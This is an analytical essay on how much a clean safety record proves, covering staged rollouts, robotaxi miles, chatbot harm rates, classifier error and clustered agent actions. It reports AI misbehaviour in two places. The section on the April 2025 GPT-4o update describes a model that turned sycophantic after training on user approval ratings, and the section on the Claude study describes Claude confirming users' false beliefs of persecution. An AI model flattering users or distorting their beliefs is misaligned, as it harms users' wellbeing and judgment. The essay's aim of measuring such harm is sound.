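After five clean years, the constant-fleet and constant-rate horizons would be five times as long, while those in the last column would be the same. Uninformative priors give very short horizons under exponential growth. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon at 95% confidence is 18 days under the flat prior and 36 days under the Jeffreys prior.

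### How much of the confidence comes from the prior

A sceptic could object that the conclusion depends mostly on the operator's initial belief. With p = 0.92 and a next stage five times the size of the record, the chance of harm was at most 8% before any operation, and the clean record lowers it only to 5%. For a next stage 100 times as large, the operator needs almost 95% confidence at the start to have 95% at the end, so the record adds almost nothing.

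Bishop and colleagues accept this for large expansions. They write that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air" and makes clear what the evidence can support. The record is more informative for smaller expansions. When exposure doubles, the record cuts the possible chance of harm from 18% to 5%. They also point out that anyone who starts operating a system must already have some confidence in it, so the method only requires the operator to state how much. It needs a single number, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete distribution that few assessors could justify.

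This is a good defence of the calculation, but the operator still has to justify the value of p. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that careful development has produced very unreliable systems. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

One possible basis for p is the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all s attempts so far, someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(s + 2). By this formula, p = 0.82 requires four earlier products without a dangerous fault, and p = 0.92 requires eleven. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that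 matter.

Doubt about the initial safety claim also dominates the risk early in operation. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe an assessor who is 99% sure that a new aircraft's accident probability is at most 1 in a billion per flight, but thinks it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The probability of an accident on the next flight could then be 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Proving an even lower rate would not help unless it also reduced the 1% doubt.

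A clean record reduces this risk slowly. In the second example, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per mission. The worst-case probability of an accident on the next mission falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free missions.

The bootstrapping method also has a narrow range of use. Because p is the probability of having no dangerous faults, a single harm caused by the design reduces p to zero and removes all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a machine that performs a simple task in a mine or factory, or for the first months of a robotaxi, but not for a large public fleet, which will eventually cause some accidents even if it is acceptably safe. For the same reason, the method does not suit a chatbot that has already given dangerous answers.

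For cars on public roads, they replace the claim that the car is faultless with the weaker claim that its harm rate is below some very low value. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that a test will have no accidents. The table gives k = 3. A car that meets the claim would have at most a 1% chance of an accident in a million kilometres, so the assessor can treat it as faultless over that distance. Beyond a few million kilometres the approximation fails, and the company needs new evidence, for example from simulation, to support a stronger claim. All these predictions also require the next stage to resemble the last, and it may not if the software or the city changes.

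### Robotaxi growth and AI launches

Waymo's total of rider-only miles rose from 56.7 million in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, doubling about every eight months. Lowering the upper bound from 1 in a million miles to 1 in 100 million takes 100 times as many clean miles. That is 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), which would take more than four years at one doubling every eight months. Since January 2023, the total has doubled about every five months on average, because growth was faster when the fleet was small. In the latest quarter, growth slowed to a pace that would double the total in ten months.

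Each clean doubling of total miles halves the upper bound on the harm rate, however fast the miles accumulate. But the next doubling adds twice as many miles as the last, so the expected number of harms during it could still be as high as three. A clean record alone therefore never shows that the next doubling is safe, no matter how many came before it. Slower growth does give a company more time to respond to any harm.

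AI developers can expand much faster. OpenAI (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model would go first to a limited set of organisations, then "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and companies that build the model into their own products.

In a hypothetical launch on a similar schedule, the next stage could quickly exceed what the clean record supports. Suppose selected organisations hold 100,000 conversations in three days without a serious harm, and paying users then hold 10 million a day. At the upper bound of 3 harms per 100,000 conversations, the first day of the wider release could bring 300 harms. If the developer began with p = 0.92, its confidence horizon would be 500,000 conversations, which paying users would reach in 72 minutes.

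But the developer could avoid this jump with little delay by opening the model to 1% of paying users and doubling the share every day, which would reach everyone in a week. A robotaxi company would need years for the same number of doublings. If the model caused no harm during that week, the horizon by the end of it would be about six days of use at 10 million conversations a day, and each further day without harm would add five more days.

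All of this depends on how quickly the developer learns of harms. If reports take two weeks to arrive, a schedule of daily doublings gives everyone access before the developer knows whether the first 1% were safe. A day without reports would not count as a clean record. The growth of evidence about a robotaxi fleet is usually limited by how quickly the fleet accumulates miles, but for an AI model the limit is more likely to be how long harms take to come to light.

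### Rates too low to prove in advance

Some requirements are so strict that no stage smaller than the full deployment can show that a system meets them. Suppose a company plans a total exposure of N and wants 95% confidence that it will cause at most H harms on average. The harm rate must then be no higher than H/N. A clean test of n units gives an upper bound of 3/n, so the test is large enough when:

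3/n ≤ H/N

n ≥ 3N/H

If H is less than 3, the test has to be larger than the deployment it is meant to justify.

The company could count the early part of the deployment as the test and apply the limit only to harms in the rest. The requirement then becomes 3(N − n)/n ≤ H, or n ≥ 3N/(H + 3). The required n is always less than N, but if H is below 3, more than half of the exposure will have happened before the company can show that it meets the limit.

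| Harms allowed, on average | Clean test before the deployment | Clean share of the deployment itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 times the deployment | 97% |
| 1 | 3 times | 75% |
| 3 | The same size | 50% |
| 30 | A tenth | 9% |
| 300 | A hundredth | 1% |

At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 120 deaths over 10 billion miles. A robotaxi operator that plans to drive that far would need 250 million miles without a death, a fortieth of the plan, to show that it would cause no more deaths than human drivers. To show that it would cause no more than one death, it would need 30 billion miles without one. An operator can compare a large fleet with a benchmark because the benchmark allows many deaths.

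In civil aviation, a critical aircraft system is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies a total of roughly 100 million flying hours. The rule of three calls for 3 billion clean hours, 30 times the fleet's lifetime total. They don't think the requirement is unreasonable, since an aircraft has many such systems, but they conclude that nobody can prove beforehand that complex software meets it.

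In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) reached the same conclusion at NASA by calculating how long a test would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

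Fixing faults during a test improves reliability more and more slowly as the test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair removes less risk.

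Engineers have also tried to prove a low failure rate for a whole system by testing its parts. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on every output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing within an hour could be as high as 1%. Showing that two versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as the whole system would need. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs are difficult for every team. An AI developer that puts several safeguards around a model faces the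 same problem when it multiplies their failure rates, because doing so assumes that they fail independently.

When regulators were assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail in at most 1 of 10,000 emergencies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system was more reliable than the original plan had assumed. The regulators accepted this weaker claim based on the design process and analysis of the software, and extensive testing after they licensed the reactor supported it. The weaker claim is practical to test, since 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure are enough for 99% confidence.

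Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure rate that can be proven depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. Since their first paper, faster computers had made much larger simulated tests practical. But when a simulation runs billions of cases, the main doubt is whether it represents real use and detects every failure, and running more cases does not resolve that doubt.

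### Choosing the size of the next stage

Morton and colleagues model a manufacturer that decides each quarter how much to test. The manufacturer receives a reward when it reaches the required confidence and incurs a penalty for each hazardous event before then. Its belief about the hazard rate follows a gamma distribution, the family behind Littlewood and Strigini's formula with a and b. Solving the model gives the number of tests with the best expected result over the remaining quarters.

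The manufacturer should test most when the observed rate is low but still uncertain, because another large test is likely to succeed and unlikely to cause much harm. If the observed rate is above the required one, a manufacturer that thinks only about the current quarter should usually stop. With a 95% confidence requirement, continuing would be justified only if the reward were at least 1,800 times the cost of one hazardous event. Morton and colleagues consider such a ratio unrealistic, especially when the hazardous event is a death.

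A manufacturer that plans several quarters ahead and expects to improve its system may reasonably continue after a poor start, but in small steps. In one set of calculations, a manufacturer that valued later quarters as much as the present one tested in 13% of the possible situations, averaging 2.2 tests in each. A manufacturer that halved the value of each successive quarter tested in 9%, averaging 3.2. Pressure to reach the market quickly therefore favours fewer, larger stages, which also have the shortest confidence horizons.

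Evidence gathered before a stage can reduce or increase the testing required. If the hazard rate estimated in simulation is half the permitted level, the manufacturer needs fewer real-world tests. If the estimate is only 10% below the limit and moderately uncertain, the manufacturer needs more tests than it would without the simulation, because the true rate could easily be above the limit. Morton and colleagues conclude that regulators should always require more testing when earlier evidence suggests that a system may not be safe enough.

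## Conversations: plentiful exposure, poorly observed harm

In mid-2025, ChatGPT users sent as many messages every two and a half hours as Waymo's cars had driven rider-only miles in total by June 2026. With that much use, a developer could rule out even extremely low harm rates if it could count every harm. But a developer sees mostly text, and much of the harm a chatbot can do happens after the user has closed the conversation or builds up so gradually that no single answer looks dangerous.

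### Messages, conversations and user-weeks

A developer can measure exposure in messages, conversations or user-weeks, where one user-week is one person using the service at least once in a given week. The same harm can look many times rarer in one unit than in another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress or dependence, both per week and per message. The last column of the table multiplies the weekly estimates by 800 million, the number of weekly users given for that month in a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

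| Sign in the text | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (1 in 670) | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the weekly figure includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

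In the other rows, the difference comes from how many messages people send and how the signs are distributed among people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and university economists, reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 1 message in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, independently of the others, about 0.26% of users would show such a sign in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so these messages come from fewer people, who send about four a week each, on average. Because of this clustering, 30 million messages from one million people provide less evidence than 30 million messages from 30 million people.

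Messages are the easiest unit to count, and they produce the most reassuring figures. They suit harm from a single answer, such as a wrong drug dose, but not harm that builds up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes some of 30 to 50 exchanges or more in which Claude kept confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The harm there comes from the conversation as a whole. If a belief grows over many conversations, the user-week or even the user-year is a better unit.

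User-weeks are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because the amount of use in a week changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the risk per message stayed the same, the harm rate per user-week could rise by up to half without any change in the model.

Whichever of these units a developer counts, much of the total carries almost no risk of a given harm. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Counting programming conversations as exposure therefore makes a harm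 to personal relationships look rarer than it is in the conversations where it can happen.

### Thirty million messages in 17 minutes

A developer needs 30 million messages without harm to exclude a harm rate of 1 in 10 million messages. ChatGPT's users send 18 billion messages a week, so they send 30 million in about 17 minutes. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.627 billion a day a year later, so the volume was doubling every 4.7 months.

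IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports on a November interview in which Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion 60 days earlier. If each user sends as many messages as users did in July 2025, together they now send 30 million messages in about ten minutes.

Exposure takes longer to accumulate in the other units. Sharma and colleagues assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, so it reaches 30 million in about seven hours. In mid-2025, ChatGPT took about 14 hours to receive 30 million messages about relationships and personal reflection. Thirty million user-weeks take at least a week, and 2.5% of ChatGPT's present users could supply them in that time.

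Before a general release, a developer has much less exposure. The next table compares a test, a small beta (a trial release to selected users) and the full service, assuming 26 messages per user per week.

| Stage | Messages | 95% upper bound if no harm occurs | Harms expected at a true rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 3,000 prompts | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| Beta with 5,000 users for a week | 129,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.013 |
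| One day of the full service, mid-2025 | 2.6 billion | 1 in 870 million | 260 |

The beta would have to run for four and a half years to reach 30 million messages, but it would be large enough to include more frequent events. At OpenAI's estimated rate, three or four of the 5,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 97%.

Test prompts are also unrepresentative of ordinary use because developers choose difficult ones. OpenAI's automated test for mental-health conversations contains more than 1,000 hard cases, and the GPT-5 model of October 2025 responded as intended in 92% of them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that error rates on such tests do not represent average use. Developers can use the 8% failure rate to compare models, but they need further assumptions to forecast how often a model will fail in public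 use.

### When the developer learns of only some harms

The table also assumes that the developer learns of every harm. Let d be the observed share, the fraction of harms that the developer learns of and counts. If the harm rate is r and each harm has the same chance d of coming to the developer's attention, then n units of exposure produce rnd observed harms on average. A record with no observed harm has the upper bound:

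rnd = 3

r = 3/(nd)

Police records capture about 68% of injury crashes among human drivers. The observed share may be far lower for many chatbot harms. A user who follows bad medical advice and falls ill may never connect the two, and has little reason to tell the developer.

| Observed share | Upper bound after one day at 2.6 billion messages | Time needed to exclude 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
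| 100% | 1 in 870 million | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 1 in 8.7 million | 28 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 in 87,000 | 115 days |

A large service could therefore make up for observing only a small share of harms if the developer knew that share, but usually nobody does. If the share could be anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, the upper bound on the harm rate is uncertain by a factor of 100, and more messages do not narrow that range.

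A developer could estimate the share by finding harms in another source, such as hospital or court records, and checking how many it already knew about. If it had recorded 3 of 300 such cases, its estimate of d would be 1%, but with a sample this small the true value could be as low as 0.27%. A cautious analyst would use the lower figure, which makes the upper bound on the harm rate 3.7 times as high. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that the developer is as likely to learn of the harms in those records as of any others, but a case serious enough to end up in court is probably easier to notice than most.

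The observed share also varies between groups of users, and for some it is close to zero. To protect privacy, Chatterji and colleagues classified no messages from users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of sharing data for training, were not logged in, or had banned or deactivated accounts. They also excluded deleted conversations. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but in a study of harm they would remove nearly all teenagers and any conversation that a user deleted because it was painful or embarrassing.

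### Harms that surface late

Even a harm that the developer will eventually hear about may take weeks or months to surface. If that delay is D, only exposure older than D can count toward a clean record. When use grows quickly, most of the exposure is recent. Let total exposure double every T. Going back by D then takes away D/T doublings, so the share of the exposure that is old enough to count is:

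2^(−D/T)

| Delay before the harm surfaces | Exposure doubles daily | Exposure doubles weekly | Exposure doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 2 weeks | 0.006% | 25% | 93% |
| 3 months | practically 0% | 0.01% | 64% |
| 6 months | practically 0% | practically 0% | 41% |

The last column matches ChatGPT's growth between June 2024 and June 2025. At that pace, a two-week delay makes little difference. The first two columns are closer to the launch of a new model, whose exposure starts from zero. If its use doubles every week and harms take three months to surface, the developer has almost no usable evidence at the end of the rollout, however many messages users have sent.

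Delay and a low observed share each reduce the usable exposure, and their effects multiply. Suppose a new model has answered 10 billion messages with no known harm, use has doubled weekly, harms surface after two weeks, and the developer learns of 1% of them. Only a quarter of the messages are old enough for harms to have surfaced, so the usable exposure is 10 billion × 0.25 × 0.01, or 25 million messages. The upper bound on the harm rate is then about 1 in 8 million messages, whereas using the full count would give 1 in 3.3 billion.

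Some harms surface sooner than others. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with average D, so that most are short and a few are very long, the usable share is 1/(1 + 0.69·D/T). With a two-week average delay and weekly doubling, this is 42%, compared with 25% if every harm took exactly two weeks. The harms that surface quickly would then make the record more informative, but the developer has to know the distribution of delays to use the formula, and it can learn how long the slowest harms take only by waiting for them.

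### Classifiers and rare signs

Developers can search conversations for harm instead of waiting for reports. People cannot read billions of messages, so an AI model usually classifies the text. The model's sensitivity is the fraction of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of harmless cases that it does not flag.

Suppose a dangerous exchange occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 10 million conversations there are 100 dangerous ones, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 flagged conversations are dangerous. For half of them to be dangerous at the same sensitivity, the classifier could wrongly flag only 9 in every million harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.9991%.

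OpenAI notes in a footnote to its estimates that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful fraction of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If both error rates are known, the analyst can correct for them with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

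true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the classifier flags 0.1009% of conversations. Subtracting the 0.1% false-alarm rate leaves 0.0009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.001%, the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

The result depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in the assumed specificity can make it badly wrong. If the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% when it is really 0.102%, the estimated harm rate more than triples, to 3.2 in 100,000.

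Analysts measure the false-positive rate by running the classifier on conversations that people have already judged harmless. With m such conversations and a false-positive rate f, the 95% margin of error that this adds to the corrected harm rate is about:

1.96 × √(f/m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula does not include the number of conversations in the service, so running the classifier on a billion more would not reduce the margin. With 100,000 labelled conversations, the margin is 22 in 100,000, which is 22 times the true harm rate. To reduce it to half the true rate, people would have to label about 190 million conversations.

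Having people review the flagged conversations takes much less work. But if reviewers wrongly confirm even 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false cases to the 90 real ones. They may also disagree about what counts as a case. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were desirable.

Reviewing flagged conversations does not reveal the cases the classifier missed. In the example, it missed ten among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. A random sample of 100,000 of these would probably contain none of the ten, and reviewers could then conclude only that the classifier misses at most 3 cases per 100,000 conversations. That limit is three times the true rate of all dangerous exchanges, so they could not even conclude that the classifier catches most of them.

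### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI calls its October 2025 figures initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. They come from ordinary ChatGPT use, but the post gives no confidence intervals or classifier error rates. With so many messages, sampling error is probably a smaller problem than classifier error. A classifier with 99.99% specificity would flag 0.01% of messages even if none came from a user with psychosis or mania, and 0.01% is the figure OpenAI reports. OpenAI may have corrected for false alarms, so the estimate could still be right, but outsiders cannot judge how accurate it is.

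OpenAI also measured how often the model's own responses fell short. For mental-health conversations, it estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut such responses by 65% in ordinary use. On the hard test cases, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model, found 39% fewer undesired responses. These results are compatible because the comparisons use different conversations and two different older models. None of them measures how many fewer people came to harm.

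Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two elsewhere, published more of their method. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. One model removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers then worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

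Most of the ratings assess a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For conversations with at least moderate potential, the stronger model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | 95% interval | Approximate count |
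|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | – | 1,140 |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% | 0.045–0.052% | 720 |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% | 0.016–0.021% | 270 |
| Signs of value judgments actually distorted | None found | – | 0 |

The cases include users who came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later told Claude they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rates and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. They expect the rates to differ between chatbots, so this is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

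The intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but they account only for sampling error. In a validation test, the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. If it missed a tenth of the distorted-belief cases, the true rate would be 0.053%, which is outside the published interval. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but it could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". Sharma and colleagues say that the results are not high-precision estimates.

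The last row records no cases in 1.5 million conversations, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1 in 500,000. This bound applies only to distortion that a user reveals in the same conversation and that the classifier recognises. The share of all distortion that meets both conditions is unknown, so the overall rate could be well above the bound. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may take years to notice that their values have shifted, and may never tell the chatbot. They also report an approval rate for conversations with signs of distorted value judgments in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, so the classifier evidently found some there.

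In that second sample, which covers late 2024 to late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from other possible causes. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

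### What a comparison would need

Neither company's study shows whether the chatbot caused the problem. OpenAI's estimates count signs of distress in what users write, and the company notes that such distress exists in every society. Some of the 0.07% would have had symptoms of psychosis or mania without ChatGPT. The chatbot may have made some of them worse and helped others get treatment, but the percentage would be the same either way. The Claude study comes closer to showing causation because it examines what the chatbot said and how the user reacted, but it has no comparison group of similar people who did not use Claude or used a different version.

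Staged rollouts offer a natural way to create such a group. A developer can give a new model to a random selection of users while others keep the old one, then run the same classifier on both groups. If the classifier has the same error rates in each, the false alarms cancel:

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate therefore no longer limits detection, and more conversations help again. With the classifier described earlier, a developer would need about 155 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would collect enough for both groups in just over three days. Smaller groups are enough for more frequent signs. If every flag were correct, detecting a 20% rise from OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%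 would take about 490,000 users in each group for one week. The two groups together would make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's current users.

The weak point is the assumption that the classifier has the same error rates in both groups. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation may be affected by the new model's style, for example by flagging fewer conversations when the model sounds more cautious. The developer should therefore check a sample from each group by hand. A week may also be too short for a harm that grows over months, and the comparison would still measure only signs of harm in text. To find out whether more people were injured, researchers would have to follow the two groups outside the chatbot, with the users' consent or through health records.

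### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind before it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, but missed that the update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

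Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update, and the company's other tests generally looked good, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

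The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. If message volume grew steadily between the two counts by Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT was receiving about 2 billion messages a day, so the new version may have answered several billion.

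The trial failed because nobody was counting sycophantic answers. The share of them observed was effectively zero, so ten times as many users would not have helped. Sycophancy was common enough for the company to notice it within days, so a small sample would have been enough. If, for example, the share of sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 15%, reviewers grading about 110 answers from each version would have had an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

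The measure that OpenAI did use was biased in favour of the fault. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The company then judged the result by the same kind of rating, and a model trained to win approval was likely to score well whether or not its answers were good for people.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. OpenAI said launching it was "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user ratings are good. It also planned an optional early stage for users who want to give direct feedback. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

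The early stage will help detect faults that annoy users, but it will probably help less with faults they enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they would have had no reason to complain to the developer.

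## Agent actions: what to count when failures are linked

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so a developer can quickly collect a million actions without harm. But actions within a run depend on one another, and all copies of a model share its faults. A million linked actions may therefore provide no more evidence than a thousand independent trials.

### Actions, runs, agent-hours and deployments

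| Unit | Harms it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as one command or message | Slips that can happen at any step | The steps in a run share one plan and its earlier mistakes |
| Run, one task from start to finish | Harm that follows from how the agent understood the task | Runs vary greatly in length |
| Agent-hour, one agent working for one hour | Harm that becomes more likely the longer an agent works | A faster model does more in an hour |
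| Deployment, one model with one set of instructions, tools and permissions | Faults in the model or its set-up | A developer has few of them |

Counting runs can give a very different measure of exposure from counting hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. The median stretch is about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Ten thousand 45-second stretches add up to 125 agent-hours, while ten thousand 45-minute stretches add up to 7,500. If the harm rate per hour were constant, the longer stretches would carry 60 times the risk. The amount of output in an agent-hour also varies, since one setting makes the same model produce output 2.5 times as fast.

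Actions are the easiest unit to collect, but most of them cannot cause the harm in question. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (the actions an agent takes through software) by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. If none of them had done any damage, the upper bound would be about 1 harm in 2,700 irreversible actions, rather than the 3 in a million we would get by counting every tool call.

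A human also appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. The other 27%, about 270,000 calls, are the closest equivalent to rider-only miles. Anthropic found that its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the unsupervised share may be higher.

### A million actions in a thousand runs

Suppose a developer records a million harm-free actions in 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each. If actions fail independently, the upper bound is 3 harmful actions per million. At that rate, about 0.3% of runs would contain a harmful action.

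Now suppose that an agent either understands its task or misunderstands it from the start, and that if it misunderstands, every action it takes is harmful. The developer then has only 1,000 trials, and the upper bound is 3 bad runs in 1,000, or 0.3% again. But each bad run contains 1,000 harmful actions, so the next million actions could include an average of 3,000 harmful ones instead of 3.

The bound per run is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how actions within a run are linked. A developer who knows little about those links should therefore count runs, provided the runs are independent.

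Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much evidence clustering removes. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation

The correlation is 0 if the actions in a run fail independently of each other, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of actions by the design effect gives the number of independent actions that would be equally informative.

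| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Independent actions that a million are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If reviewers find 2,000 harmful actions in the million, the estimated rate is 0.2%. Treating the actions as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.19% to 0.21%. With a correlation of 0.1, the interval is about ten times as wide (√101), from 0.11% to 0.29%.

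Longer runs would add little evidence. If each run had 2,000 actions instead of 1,000, the two million actions would still be equivalent to only about 10,000 independent ones. Doubling the number of runs instead would double the evidence.

### When a whole stage shares one cause

Runs can also be linked, because a stage usually involves one model with one set of instructions. A shared problem, such as a badly worded instruction or a faulty tool, may then affect the harm rate in every run, so some stages will have a high rate and others a low one.

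If the rate varies between stages according to a gamma distribution, the number of harms in a stage follows a negative binomial distribution. It has a mean, μ, and a shape, k. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, so a smaller k means more variation, and a very large k gives the Poisson model. The 95% bound comes from the chance of no harm, as before:

(1 + μ/k)^(−k) = 0.05

μ = k × (20^(1/k) − 1)

| Shape k | Expected harms that a clean record excludes | Clean runs needed to exclude 1 in 10,000 |
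|---|---|---|
| Very large (independent harms) | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41,000 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 69,000 |
| 1 | 19 | 190,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2 million |

The bound rises so steeply because a clean stage may just have happened to have a low harm rate. With a shape of 1, about one stage in ten has less than a tenth of the average harm rate, and with a shape of 0.5, one in four does.

These larger bounds apply to the average rate over all the conditions the agent might meet. The rule of three still holds for the conditions in the stage, if runs are independent once those conditions are fixed. A developer with 30,000 runs without a failure can therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 for that set-up, but may not be able to rule it out for the next customer's.

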